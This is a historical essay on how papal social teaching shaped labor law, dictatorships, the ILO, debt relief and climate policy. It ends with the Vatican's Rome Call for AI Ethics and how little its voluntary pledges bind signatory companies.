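In November 1907 the Australian judge Henry Bournes Higgins set a family wage on his own authority. A 1906 law had taxed Australian-made farm machinery but exempted manufacturers whose labor conditions were "fair and reasonable". Parliament had not defined the phrase, and Higgins complained that it had left a judge to settle a political question. He had 112 applications for exemption and chose H. V. McKay's as a test case. McKay made harvesters in one of the largest factories.

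Higgins spent 20 days hearing the case. He rejected the market rate as a standard, since Parliament would have had no reason to require fair pay if "fair" meant whatever workers could get by bargaining. He chose instead "the normal needs of the average employee" in a civilized community, and when he invited the lawyers to suggest an alternative, they could not. He then took evidence on the cost of food, rent and clothing, much of it from workers' wives. He decided that an unskilled man with a wife and three children needed 7 shillings a day, or 42 shillings for a six-day week. Unskilled men had been getting at most 6 shillings a day. An employer who wanted the exemption had to pay the new rate even if he made no profit. Pius XI, however, later taught that wages should depend partly on what a business could afford.

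Higgins wrote that the wage should provide "a condition of frugal comfort estimated by current human standards". In the English translation of *Rerum Novarum* now in general use, Leo XIII asks for enough to support "a frugal and well-behaved wage-earner", which is only loosely similar. But in a translation that circulated in 1891, he asks for enough to keep the worker "in reasonable and frugal comfort". If Higgins saw that version or a newspaper report of it, he would have read the phrase "frugal comfort" there.

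Bob Hawke, a former prime minister, and Michael Kirby, a former High Court judge, believed that Higgins drew on the pope's ideas. According to The Catholic Weekly, Hawke said in 2010 that rereading the judgment felt like reading a rephrasing of the encyclical. Kirby said in 2004 that Higgins had embraced Leo's ideas in the 1890s, which he considered significant for a man with an Ulster Protestant background. The Jesuit Frank Brennan is skeptical in a lecture published by Australian Catholic University (2017). Higgins, the son of a Church of Ireland clergyman, supported home rule for Ireland and was on good terms with Melbourne's Catholic archbishop, so he could easily have heard about the encyclical. Brennan accepts the resemblance but wants more evidence that the encyclical led to the judgment.

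Historians of Australian wages have found other sources for the ruling. Seven shillings a day was already the living wage on some public works, and Higgins may have been trying to restore unskilled pay to its level before the depression of the 1890s. The idea of a wage based on needs was also older than the encyclical. In 1890 the Queensland politician Samuel Griffith proposed a bill under which wages could not fall below what would keep a worker and his family in health and reasonable comfort.

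Higgins did not credit Leo. He wrote in 1922 that he had had "no teacher other than experience", and he told the American lawyer Felix Frankfurter that his court had "invented principles, if you like". But a Protestant judge had reasons not to acknowledge a pope's influence, so these statements do not rule it out. He probably used a phrase that the encyclical had helped to circulate, but he based the amount on Australian evidence.

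The ruling lasted less than a year, because in 1908 the High Court held that the 1906 law was invalid. Griffith, by then chief justice, was in the majority, and Higgins dissented. But Higgins was also president of the federal arbitration court, which settled industrial disputes, and he used the same standard there until he left in 1921. By the 1920s the minimum wage he had first set in 1907 applied to most of the workforce, according to the Fair Work Commission, the tribunal that sets Australia's minimum wage today. Higgins established a family wage in about fifteen years, while John A. Ryan never won one in decades of campaigning in the United States. Higgins could do so only because Parliament had created a court with power over wages and unions brought their disputes to it.

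Higgins's standard did not match many workers' circumstances. The poet Mary Gilmore wrote to him in 1909 that the whole community, not employers alone, should support families. Higgins replied that his duty was to carry out the law as Parliament had written it. In 1920 the chairman of a government commission on the basic wage pointed out that industry was paying for 450,000 wives and 2.1 million children who did not exist. Women had a separate, lower minimum until 1972 because Higgins had assumed that they supported only themselves.

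### Costa Rica's alliance of 1943

On 15 September 1943 President Rafael Ángel Calderón Guardia, Archbishop Víctor Manuel Sanabria and the Communist leader Manuel Mora marched together in San José, Costa Rica, to celebrate a new labor code. Calderón's government had created a social insurance fund in 1941. In 1943 it also amended the constitution to add a chapter of social guarantees, including a minimum wage, an eight-hour day and the right to form unions. The chapter refers to the Christian principle of social justice, so the church plainly influenced at least its wording.

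Calderón contributed the presidency and a majority in Congress. He was a doctor who had come across Catholic social thought while studying in Belgium, and he won the 1940 election with more than 80% of the vote. His government presented the reforms as applied Catholicism. But as a member of Congress he had proposed no social protection for workers, and he did not campaign on it in 1940. Díaz Arias reports in *La invención del populismo en Costa Rica* (2014) that the Catholic wing of the governing party planned the reforms between 1938 and 1940 and kept them secret until Calderón took office. Molina Jiménez argues in *Orígenes de la reforma social en Costa Rica* (2006) that the reforms were originally meant to win urban workers' votes from the Communists, who had become the party's main rivals in the cities.

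The Communists contributed organized workers and some of the ideas. Their program already called for social insurance, and they had won more than 10% of the vote in 1940. When Calderón took up their demands, they risked losing their reason to exist, so from 1941 they began to support him and to claim part of the credit. Mora told his party in March 1942 that the insurance law would fail unless workers mobilized to defend it. Calderón needed the help because his predecessor, León Cortés, had left the governing party in 1941 with his followers. *Calderón Guardia, Rafael Ángel*, a short biography from the University of São Paulo, adds that Calderón had lost the support of the coffee oligarchy.

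Sanabria gave the reforms the church's approval from the start, and the government meanwhile began to repeal nineteenth-century laws that restricted religious education and monastic orders. An alliance with Communists was much harder to justify, because in 1937 Pius XI had forbidden Catholics to collaborate with communism, and the Costa Rican clergy had preached against it for a decade. On 13 June 1943 the Communists dissolved their party and founded a new one, Vanguardia Popular (Popular Vanguard), which declared that it was not communist. Mora wrote to ask Sanabria whether Catholics could join, and Sanabria answered the next day that they could. Molina Jiménez infers from the quick reply that the real negotiations had taken place earlier. The Vatican approved the decision without reservation.

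The government would probably still have created social insurance in 1941 without the church, because it wanted to win the Communists' voters. Archbishop Sanabria made more difference in 1943. If he had objected to the alliance with Mora, Calderón could not easily have joined it and kept his Catholic supporters, and without the alliance the labor code would have had fewer defenders.

Gaining this influence divided the church. One priest told Sanabria directly that the hierarchy had gone too far into electoral politics. According to a report from the American embassy, a secret group of anticommunist businessmen heard in August 1944 that the bishop of Alajuela was organizing priests against communism.

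Sanabria also lost control of the Catholic unions. He had sponsored a new federation, named after *Rerum Novarum*, the pope's letter on labor, to keep Vanguardia Popular from monopolizing the organization of workers. Its leader, the priest Benjamín Núñez, gradually moved it to the opposition. In April 1945 a group of coffee growers, who were large employers, agreed to pay the federation's debts and give it a monthly subsidy. They added 10,000 colones on condition that it march separately from the Communist unions on May Day, and it did. Sanabria left Núñez in place because dismissing him might have split the clergy further and because he valued having a priest among the opposition's leaders.

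After a disputed election in 1948, the opposition won a short civil war, and Núñez became labor minister. The new government broke up the parties of Calderón and Mora and was so hostile to unions that even the Catholic federation suffered. But it kept the social reforms because it wanted the votes of people who benefited from them. Molina Jiménez concludes that the current of social Catholicism behind the reforms disappeared after the war. By then the reforms had their own supporters and could survive without the alliance that had produced them.

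### Austria and Portugal: papal teaching under dictators

Engelbert Dollfuss, the chancellor of Austria, used Catholic social teaching itself to justify a dictatorship, whereas Núñez and the coffee growers used the name of an encyclical against Sanabria's policy. Dollfuss came from the Catholic Christian Social Party and had governed without parliament since March 1933. In February 1934 his forces defeated an uprising by socialist workers, and he banned the Social Democratic Party and its unions. On 1 May he proclaimed a constitution that derived all law from God and promised to organize the country by occupation. He presented the constitution as an application of *Quadragesimo Anno*, Pius XI's encyclical of 1931. A single official union, whose leaders the government appointed, replaced the independent ones, and the Christian unions had to give up their independence too.

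In Portugal, António de Oliveira Salazar, an economist who had been active in Catholic politics, introduced a constitution in 1933 that declared the country a corporative republic. That September, a labor statute banned strikes and lockouts and provided for official unions organized by occupation. Existing unions had to accept state control or close. Workers attempted a general strike in January 1934, and the police crushed it.

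Dollfuss and Salazar both took control of workers at once but were slow to build the joint bodies of employers and workers that Pius XI had proposed. Austria had planned seven occupational bodies and had set up only two when Germany annexed it in 1938. Portugal did not create its first corporations until the 1950s. The delay suggests that carrying out the pope's plan was not the two rulers' main aim, since these joint bodies were its central part.

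Several features of *Quadragesimo Anno* nevertheless made it useful to them. Pius XI told governments to make the restoration of vocational bodies an aim of their social policy, so a ruler could claim a papal mandate to reorganize the economy. He condemned class conflict and wrote that nobody could be both a good Catholic and a true socialist, which helped Dollfuss justify the ban on socialist organizations. His criticism of Mussolini's system was mild and indirect. He also did not say the new bodies needed an elected parliament above them, because popes at the time held that the church could accept many forms of government.

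Defenders of the encyclical reply that Pius XI wanted people to form vocational bodies freely, with the state's help but not under its control, in keeping with subsidiarity. Oswald von Nell-Breuning, the German Jesuit who drafted most of the text, spent much of his later life explaining that it described a way of organizing society, not a type of state. He also reported that Pius XI had written the passage on Italy himself, and that readers had missed the criticism in it.

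This defense is convincing as an interpretation of the text, because a government that abolishes unions and appoints the leaders of their replacement violates *Rerum Novarum* as well as subsidiarity. It is less convincing as an account of how the church behaved. The Austrian bishops supported Dollfuss, and Austria's treaty with the Holy See took effect on the same day as his constitution. In June 1931, weeks after *Quadragesimo Anno*, Pius XI had publicly attacked Mussolini's government for closing Catholic youth groups, but he made no comparable protest about the Austrian unions.

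Both dictatorships would very probably have suppressed free unions even without *Quadragesimo Anno*. Mussolini, whose protection Dollfuss needed against Nazi Germany, was urging him to crush the socialists. Salazar's labor statute borrowed from Italy's Labor Charter of 1927, which was four years older than the encyclical. The encyclical did give Dollfuss a Catholic justification and the outline of a constitution. Because it was vague, he could fill in the details himself.

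### A priest at the International Labour Organization

The victors of the First World War founded the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1919 as part of the peace settlement. It drafts conventions on working conditions, which bind only the countries that ratify them. Each country sends four delegates to the annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The ILO's staff work in the International Labour Office.

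Catholics had supported international labor law for decades before the ILO was founded. In 1893 Leo XIII approved a plan for a workers' congress on the subject, arguing that if each nation made its own laws, countries with weaker protection could undersell the rest. The preamble to the ILO's constitution contains a similar argument. The Holy See also joined the International Association for Labor Legislation, founded in 1900, which prepared the first international conventions on working conditions. *Catholics and the International Labor Organization* (Le Roy, 1939), a pamphlet by a Jesuit on the ILO's staff, reports that the Holy See paid dues and sent a delegate. In March 1919 the Christian unions asked for an international labor institute with delegates from governments, employers and workers.

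But socialist unions had wanted such a body too, and Joblin (2003), in *Quatre-vingts ans de présence jésuite au BIT*, credits them with getting it into the peace treaty. *Coincidence, synchronicity or symbiosis?* (2015), a study of parallels between Catholic teaching and the ILO, also acknowledges that social democrats, humanists and liberals played a part.

Pius XI saw Leo's influence in the postwar labor principles, but the best-known of them, that labor is not merely a commodity, came more directly from the American labor movement. Congress put almost the same words into an antitrust law in 1914 at the urging of Samuel Gompers's union federation, and Gompers later chaired the commission that drafted the ILO's constitution.

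Albert Thomas, the ILO's first director, was a French socialist who had run his country's arms production during the war. He wanted Catholic support for practical reasons. Joblin explains that governments and employers had accepted the ILO in 1919 because they feared that the Russian revolution would spread, and that they lost interest once the danger passed. Thomas concluded that they would adopt new protections only under pressure from public opinion. He saw that *Rerum Novarum* had inspired a large movement of organized Christians, so he praised the encyclical generously. John A. Ryan, in his foreword to Le Roy's pamphlet, quotes Thomas as saying that parts of the ILO's labor charter and of *Rerum Novarum* were practically identical. Because Thomas was seeking allies, his praise is better evidence that he needed Catholic support than that the encyclical had influenced the charter's drafters.

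In 1920 Thomas approached Willem Nolens, a priest who led the Dutch Catholic party and represented his government on the ILO's governing body. Thomas also visited the Vatican at least twice. The talks led the Office to appoint a French Jesuit, André Arnou, to its staff in 1926.

Arnou and his successors were civil servants who advised the director on religious matters and kept in touch with Catholic organizations. They could explain church teaching to colleagues and warn the director how Christian groups would react to a proposal. Joblin, who held the post from 1956 to 1981, says these reactions could advance a policy, as they did with economic development, or hold it back, as with some population policies. But the priests were not chaplains and did not represent the Holy See. As staff members, they had no vote on conventions and could not commit a government or a union to anything.

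The ILO's structure also kept most Catholic organizations from voting. Zaragori's *Faire entendre une voix catholique* explains that Catholics had been prominent in the association of 1900, but few attended the early ILO conferences as delegates. Seats for workers and employers went to the most representative national organizations, which were seldom Christian. The Netherlands, however, chose a Christian unionist as its workers' delegate, and the international court in The Hague upheld the choice. Nolens presided over the conference in 1926, and Heinrich Brauns, the German priest and former labor minister, did so in 1929. Their governments had chosen both men because Catholic parties were strong at home.

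The adviser's position was also insecure. Conservative Catholics disliked the arrangement and forced Arnou out in 1932, and the Office's director had to intervene to get another Jesuit appointed the following year. The post then survived for decades, even when the Office cut its staff, so successive directors evidently found it useful. It is harder to show that the post changed any rule. Joblin names no convention whose content came from one of the priests, though he had good reason to mention one.

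Thomas made a similar arrangement with Protestants. *L'Organisation Internationale du Travail et les milieux chrétiens (1919-1969)* (Zaragori, 2018) dates the Protestant adviser's service from 1927 to 1940. That year the director moved a small part of the staff to Canada to escape the war. He told the Jesuit adviser to come but ended the Protestant's contract. In 1956 the World Council of Churches, an international body of mainly Protestant and Orthodox churches, asked for a new Protestant adviser. The director-general refused, telling Joblin that Catholicism had a single authority to deal with and that the Office could not take on a representative of every other religion.

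## Papal appeals on debt and climate since the 1990s

By the 1990s popes could rely much less on the organizations that had helped turn their teaching into labor law. Italy's Christian Democrats, who had helped write a family wage into the constitution, broke up in 1994, and fewer European Catholics went to Mass. Popes could still appeal directly to governments and the public, as John Paul II did on the debts of poor countries and Francis did on climate change. John Paul's appeal helped get a reluctant US Congress to fund debt relief. Francis's had little measurable effect on American opinion, and its effect on the Paris agreement is doubtful.

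### Jubilee 2000

Martin Dent, who taught at Keele University in England, thought of the debt campaign in the early 1990s. The biblical book of Leviticus describes a jubilee every fifty years, when slaves go free and families recover their land. Dent wanted rich countries to mark the year 2000 by writing off the debts of the poorest ones. Christian Aid and other British charities joined him and launched Jubilee 2000 in April 1996, according to political scientist Joshua Busby's *Bono Made Jesse Helms Cry* (2007). John Paul II had suggested something similar in a 1994 letter about the coming jubilee year, and he backed debt relief again in January 1999.

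The national campaigns agreed to demand a one-time cancellation of the poorest countries' unpayable debts by the end of 2000, through a fair and open process. In May 1998 about 50,000 people formed a human chain around a summit of rich countries in Birmingham, and 30,000 surrounded the next one in Cologne in June 1999. Most of these protesters came from church groups and church-linked charities.

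Creditors had already started to forgive some debts. In 1996 the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) set up the Heavily Indebted Poor Countries Initiative, mainly at the urging of the British finance minister and the World Bank's president. But by July 1998 only Uganda had completed the process. At Cologne, the governments promised about $27 billion in further relief, measured as the present value of future payments.

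### How the argument reached Congress

President Bill Clinton pledged $920 million over three years as the American share, but he needed Congress to provide it. In late 1999 Congress approved $123 million for debts owed directly to the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Debt Reduction* (2000), Congress barred using this money for debts owed to the World Bank and other international lenders.

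The campaigners had no mass movement in the United States, and their national rally in April 2000 drew 6,000 people. They concentrated instead on the few legislators who could block the money, most of them Republican committee chairs. Busby interviewed many of the people involved to find out what had changed those legislators' minds.

Several of the most important supporters of debt relief backed it for non-religious reasons. Treasury Secretary Larry Summers thought it was "phony" to keep lending countries money so they could repay old loans. Jim Leach, the Republican who sponsored the House bill, also approached debt relief as a financial issue. John Kasich, who chaired the House Budget Committee, liked the idea that poor countries could spend the savings on schools and clinics.

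Religious arguments mattered more for two Southern conservatives. Spencer Bachus of Alabama chaired a subcommittee that could have stopped the bill. He heard from churchgoers in his district, became one of the bill's strongest supporters, and called it "a gift of life" in honor of Christ's birth. Jesse Helms of North Carolina, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had long compared foreign aid to throwing money down ratholes. Christian conservatives had already approached him by the time the rock singer Bono explained the biblical jubilee to him in September 2000. A former aide thought Helms's support could sway up to 25 of the most conservative senators.

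Pressure from churches also wore down opponents. Sonny Callahan, another Alabama Republican, controlled the House's foreign aid spending and held up the money for months. He complained that the campaign had "the pope and every missionary in the world involved in this thing". He gave way once he saw supporters had the votes to overrule him.

The best evidence that these arguments changed an outcome is from July 2000, when the House voted 216 to 211 to add $155 million for debts owed to international lenders. Nearly all the votes in favor came from Democrats, but 26 Republicans also voted for the measure, including Bachus and several other religious conservatives. It would have failed if three of those Republicans had voted against it. In October Congress approved $435 million in all, under the added pressure of a possible presidential veto of the budget.

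The pope himself deserves less of the credit. Bachus and Helms were Baptists and owed him no obedience. An argument from Leviticus moved them. Baptists and Catholics both accept Leviticus as scripture, but the two men heard the argument mostly from fellow Protestants. John Paul II helped make the campaign respectable and hard to dismiss as left-wing, as Callahan's complaint suggests.

Religious arguments had little effect in Japan, which, with France, held more than half of the debt owed directly to the seven large creditor governments. Japan's finance ministry thought that forgiving loans would make borrowers less willing to repay. Campaigners and other governments therefore presented debt relief as a test of Japan's standing in the world. In April 2000, three months before it hosted the next summit, Japan agreed to cancel everything the poorest countries owed it directly.

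### How much debt creditors cancelled

In 2005, after a second campaign, the rich countries agreed to cancel qualifying countries' remaining debts to the World Bank, the IMF and the African Development Bank. The World Bank's *Relieving the World's Poorest Countries of Unmanageable Debt Burdens* puts total relief under the two programs at more than $100 billion for 37 countries, 31 of them in Africa. Somalia, the last of the 37, finished the process in December 2023.

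The relief freed money in government budgets. Before it began, eligible countries spent slightly more on debt payments than on health and education combined, according to the IMF's *Debt Relief Under the Heavily Indebted Poor Countries Initiative* (2023). Since then, they have spent about five times as much on health, education and other social services as on debt payments. Because participation was voluntary, some creditors outside the main group never provided their share of the relief.

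Jubilee 2000 can claim at most part of the credit for the $100 billion in debt relief, since creditors had begun granting relief before its campaign had any influence and would never have collected much of the money. But they had little reason of their own to reopen the 1996 program so soon. Summers told Busby that the administration could have refused and "it wouldn't have been a political disaster". Without the campaign, the poorest countries would probably have received less relief, and later.

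### *Laudato Si'* and American opinion

Francis published *Laudato Si'*, the first encyclical devoted to the environment, on 18 June 2015. He accepted the scientific consensus that people are warming the climate, stressed the harm to the poor, and called for a move away from fossil fuels. Belief in climate change depended heavily on party in the United States, so researchers could test there whether a pope would persuade Catholics to disagree with their political allies.

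*Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) analyzed telephone interviews with 2,755 American adults, including an extra sample of 711 Catholics. About half answered in the week before the encyclical's release and half in the two weeks after. Hearing about the encyclical had almost no overall relationship with concern about climate change (standardized coefficient 0.01), while more conservative respondents tended to be less concerned (−0.32).

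Within that average, liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than liberals who had not, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than those who had not. Catholics split the same way as everyone else. The coefficient for this widening gap between liberals and conservatives was −0.11, which Li and colleagues call small.

Conservative Catholics who knew of the encyclical also rated the pope as less credible on climate change than those who did not. Two Catholic politicians had already given them arguments for discounting his views. Jeb Bush said that he did not get his economic policy from the pope, and Rick Santorum wanted to leave science to scientists. Both relied on a limit that Pius XI had accepted when he disclaimed authority over technical matters.

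People with strong views on climate may have been more likely to notice the news, so Li and colleagues also examined 602 people interviewed both before and after the release. The 175 who learned of the encyclical in between did not become significantly more polarized. Conservatives in this group still lowered their opinion of the pope's credibility, although Catholics may have done so less than others. The finding about credibility is therefore better supported than the finding that the encyclical backfired.

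A second study looks more favorable to Francis. Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities surveyed the same people, 905 according to Commonweal, in spring 2015 and again in October. Quartz's *The Pope Francis effect* reports that the share of Catholics who thought global warming was happening rose from 64% to 74%, while the share among all Americans rose from 62% to 66%. George Mason University's *The Francis Effect* (2015) concluded that his teaching had contributed to greater public engagement.

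Their second survey came after Francis had toured the United States in September, so it may have picked up an effect that Li and colleagues had looked for too early. But it had no comparison group of people who had missed the news, and much else happened in those six months. Only 6% of Catholics said the pope had influenced their views a lot, and another 6% said some, according to Religion News Service (2015). The National Catholic Reporter reports that in a separate national survey that fall, 15% of Americans said the encyclical had made them more convinced of warming and 3% said it had made them less convinced, with similar results among Catholics. Brookings points out that severe droughts had also raised concern. The same problems will affect any before-and-after survey on *Magnifica Humanitas*.

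Many Catholics did not hear about the encyclical from their church. In a July 2015 survey cited by Li and colleagues, 40% of American Catholics had heard of it, but only about 9% of American Catholics had heard about it at Mass. The Japan Times (2025) describes a study of more than 12,000 columns by American bishops, many of whom ignored climate change or distanced themselves from it or from the encyclical. Francis had no equivalent of Germany's Volksverein to teach his letter. He depended largely on news organizations, and conservative ones argued against him.

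### *Laudato Si'* and the Paris agreement

An encyclical could influence diplomats even if it failed to move voters. Francis timed the release of *Laudato Si'* to affect the climate talks that opened in Paris that November, and many people involved thought he had succeeded. The UN's climate secretariat (UNFCCC) called his appeal "pivotal in building momentum" in *First Anniversary of Pope Francis’ Encyclical “Laudato Si”* (2016). In USCCB's *With Laudato Si', Pope Francis firmly planted ecology into Catholic social teaching*, the theologian Celia Deane-Drummond says the Paris agreement "may not have happened" if he had released the letter at another time.

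The chronology makes it unlikely that the encyclical Laudato si' brought about the Paris Agreement. Governments had decided in 2011 to conclude an agreement by 2015. The United States and China, the two largest emitters, announced their targets together in November 2014, seven months before the encyclical. The agreement was also easier to sign because it let each country set its own target and included no penalty for missing it.

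The evidence that Francis intervened personally is weak. In one report, he telephoned Nicaragua's president, who was reluctant to accept the deal, but a Vatican spokesman denied any direct intervention, according to the National Catholic Register's *The Vatican and Climate Change*.

Francis may have influenced some of the wording of the Paris Agreement. One participant told The Japan Times that the agreement contained moral language missing from early drafts, and credited the pope. Eco-Business' *The late pope and the Paris Agreement* notes that the phrase "Mother Earth" appears in the text. But Bolivia had promoted that phrase at the United Nations for years, and it is in the preamble, which doesn't require anyone to cut emissions. Francis was disappointed with what followed. According to Scientific American's *Three Ways Pope Francis Influenced Global Climate Action*, he wrote in 2023 that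 most countries had failed to carry out the agreement.

### The papal visit to Brazil in 1991

The evidence that a pope can change people's minds is better for contraception, a more personal subject. John Paul II spoke against it during a tour of Brazil in October 1991, while a large health survey happened to be under way there. *Persuasion* (Bassi and Rasul, 2017) therefore compares people interviewed shortly before, during and after the visit. The date of an interview had little to do with a person's beliefs, so a sudden change between these groups probably came from the visit. This avoids the main weakness of the climate surveys, where people who had heard the message differed from those who had not.

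After the visit, the share of people intending to use contraception fell by more than 40%, and births rose about nine months later. But when Bassi and Rasul followed births over a longer period, they found that couples had changed when they had children, but not how many. The American Economic Association sums up the result by saying that the message had "no real lasting influence".

A newer working paper on papal visits to 13 countries estimates 220,000 to 251,000 additional births in the following two to five years, according to the Kellogg Institute at the University of Notre Dame. Births rose most where the pope had spoken about marriage, abortion or contraception, and fell where he had condemned premarital sex. This suggests people responded to what he said and not just to the excitement of a visit. The effects were strongest in non-Catholic, wealthy and educated households, so obedience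 to the church is unlikely to explain them. Some of these births may also have happened earlier than they otherwise would have.

### Why the appeal on debt achieved more

If papal persuasion fades as quickly as it did in Brazil, a campaign needs a decision soon after the appeal. Jubilee 2000 had an easily remembered deadline and a request legislators could grant by voting for a sum of money. Francis asked for a change in how whole economies produce and use energy, and left governments to work out the amounts and dates.

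The deadline alone cannot have been decisive, because the Paris talks had one too. Environmental groups also lobbied for climate action in many countries, as debt campaigners had for debt relief. But the debt campaign had an advantage in the United States, where local clergy urged churchgoers to write to Congress and conservative Protestants took part. Few American priests or bishops did as much for *Laudato Si'*.

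Cost probably mattered most. The debts owed directly to the United States came to 0.08% of its annual economic output, and the Treasury did not expect to recover most of that money. No American industry would have lost business if Uganda had stopped repaying its debts. Cutting emissions, however, would raise costs for many voters and threaten coal and oil companies, which could pay for their own lobbyists. Busby also thinks debt relief had the better chance because it required less change, though he points out that Japan and Canada backed the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on emissions despite high costs. Canada later withdrew, in 2011, after missing its target by a wide margin.

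The debt campaign's narrow request also limited what it could achieve. The campaign asked for one cancellation and made no rule about future lending, and its main organization closed at the end of 2000. Heinrich Brauns's unemployment insurance, by contrast, was a permanent law. Development Finance International's *Debt and Development Crisis Worsens* (2025) calculates that debt payments now take an average of 45% of government revenue across developing countries, about twice the level in low-income countries before the relief.

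## The Rome Call: what a voluntary pledge has changed

When the Vatican began to organize around AI in 2020, it asked technology companies to sign a statement of principles, the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Jubilee 2000, by contrast, had asked legislators for a sum of money by a fixed date. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body best known for its work on medical ethics, proposed the Rome Call, and any organization can apply to join. The first companies signed nearly seven years ago, which is long enough to look for changes in what they do.

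### What the first signatories agreed to

Five people signed the Call in Rome on 28 February 2020: Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, the Academy's president; Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; John Kelly, an executive vice president of IBM; Qu Dongyu, the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization; and Paola Pisano, Italy's minister of innovation. David Sassoli, the president of the European Parliament, gave a speech, but the RenAIssance Foundation's *The First Signatories* does not list him. Pisano left office a year later, and her signature could not bind her successor or the Italian parliament.

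The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) covers three "impact areas". Under ethics, it asks that AI serve every human being, discriminate against no one and protect the planet, and that people know when they are dealing with a machine. Under education, it asks for new school curricula and for help for elderly and disabled people. Under rights, it proposes a "duty of explanation", which would inform people of the logic behind an automated decision. It also encourages new regulation of technologies that threaten human rights, such as facial recognition.

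Little in the text is specific to papal social teaching. It calls for machines to support people and not gradually replace them, but it does not mention wages, unions or dismissals. *AI and Ethics*, from the American interfaith group AI and Faith, points out that the text quotes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and never refers to God. These features made it easier for companies and other religions to sign.

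The Call ends with six principles of "algor-ethics", its term for ethics built into AI from the start of design. The table compares them with the shorter versions on the organizers' website (RenAIssance Foundation, *The call*) and with the six principles Microsoft published in 2018.

| Principle in the signed text | Version on the website | Microsoft's principle |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency: AI must "in principle" be explainable | Everyone must be able to understand AI systems | Transparency |
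| Inclusion: AI should take account of everyone's needs and benefit everyone | AI must not discriminate against anyone | Inclusiveness |
| Responsibility: designers and users of AI must act responsibly and openly | Someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does | Accountability |
| Impartiality: no creating bias or acting on it | No following or creating biases | Fairness |
| Reliability: AI must be able to work reliably | AI must be reliable | Reliability and safety |
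| Security and privacy | Security and privacy | Privacy and security |

Microsoft's president therefore signed a list that closely matched his own company's. The academy may not have copied Microsoft's list, since many organizations were publishing similar ones at the time. AI and Faith compared the Call with statements from more than 30 other organizations and found its principles in line with many of them, but briefer and less fully explained than most.

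The Rome Call website states the first and third principles more strictly than the text the companies signed. A bank that used an unexplainable model to refuse loans would break the website's rule that everyone must be able to understand AI systems. Under the signed text, the bank could argue that a system need only be explainable "in principle".

### Who has signed since 2020

Pope Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation in 2021 to promote the Call. According to the foundation's *Mission Report* (2024), eight universities signed in October 2022 at a summit that IBM helped organize at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. In January 2023, Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, and Al Mahfoudh Bin Bayyah, representing the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, signed at the Vatican.

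The largest religious signing took place in Hiroshima in July 2024. Leaders from eleven religions attended, and the sixteen new signatories included Buddhists, Hindus and Bahá'ís, according to the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024). The organizers noted that 85% of people identify with a religion, and concluded that the Call was now "representative of most people on the planet". That does not follow, because most of these religions have no single authority that can sign for all their members, and few of those members are likely to have heard of the Call.

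Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest and the foundation's scientific director, presented an addendum at Hiroshima on governing generative AI, which produces text and images. The organizers' *Hiroshima Appeal* (Religions for Peace Japan, 2024) called for an end to all armed conflicts and the abolition of nuclear weapons, and asked the world to avoid using AI "to harm or destroy life". Representatives of Microsoft, IBM and Cisco attended, but the appeal came from the religious organizers, so it does not commit the companies to refuse military work.

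Cisco, which makes networking equipment, had signed that April. The chip designer Qualcomm followed in June 2025 and the business software company Salesforce in October. The foundation announced no other company on its news pages in the next thirteen months. Recent additions include a Catholic girls' school in Dallas and the Roya Institute for Global Justice.

Most developers of frontier AI appear not to have signed. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) names Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as the leading technology companies that had joined before Salesforce. It does not mention OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. By early December 2026, the foundation had not announced on its news pages that any of these five had signed, or that DeepSeek or Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, had. Of the signatories named, Microsoft comes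 closest to being a frontier developer, because it builds its own models and sells access to OpenAI's, but it signed only for itself. Anthropic has instead consulted religious thinkers about its models.

### What signatories must do and who checks

The RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us* lists four requirements for an organization: make concrete commitments to apply the principles, promote them in its field and recruit others, report the steps it has taken, and publicize the Call. In return, the organization joins a network and appears on the foundation's website. The second and fourth requirements are about spreading the Call, and a company could meet both without changing a product.

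The other two could matter more, but the foundation does not say what counts as a concrete commitment, how often a signatory must report, or whether the public can read the reports. It also does not name an inspector or a penalty. Its mission report for October 2022 to October 2023 describes conferences, signings and a research paper on migration, but does not say whether companies kept their promises. AI and Faith similarly criticizes the Call itself for not mentioning consequences for a signatory that violates a principle.

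The foundation also asks that applicants have no policies incompatible with the Call. This could work as an entry test if the foundation published its reasons for accepting each company, but its announcements are mainly welcoming statements from both sides. It has not announced rejecting any applicant or expelling any signatory.

In 2020 IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. In 2023 journalists reported that it had agreed to build a biometric system for the British government that would include facial recognition for the police. IBM replied that the system was not the kind of product it had given up. Reasonable people could disagree about this, but the Rome Call has no procedure for deciding whether such a contract is compatible with it.

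### Why the organizers chose a pledge

The Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020) records what Paglia said three days before the launch. He called the text "a document of shared commitments" and not an official text of the Academy. He said the Academy was not sponsoring the companies but sharing "without naivety, a part of the journey" with people who seriously wanted to promote the good of humanity. He expected them to be "willing even to pay the costs that may result". Benanti described the Call as an "open structure" that would start a movement.

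Neither man presented the pledge as a substitute for law. The Call says that legal regulations are indispensable "in some cases". The Academy had no authority over Microsoft or IBM, so it could only ask them to sign. A text with audits and penalties would probably have attracted fewer companies.

### Whether signing changed what companies do

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the Rome Call's effect on its signatories, so the evidence comes from what companies said when they signed, what they did afterwards, and what similar companies did without signing.

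Later signatories of the Rome Call mostly said that they already agreed with it. Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, said that the principles "align with Cisco's core belief" about trust (RenAIssance Foundation, *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, 2024). Qualcomm's chief executive said the initiative "complements our Responsible AI Principles" (RenAIssance Foundation, *Qualcomm Signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, 2025). Salesforce spoke of "deepening" a commitment, and it had set up an office for the ethical use of technology years earlier (World Economic Forum, *Responsible Use of Technology*, 2022). None of them named a practice it would give up. By contrast, when American steel companies promised in 1923 to end the twelve-hour day, many of their men were still working it.

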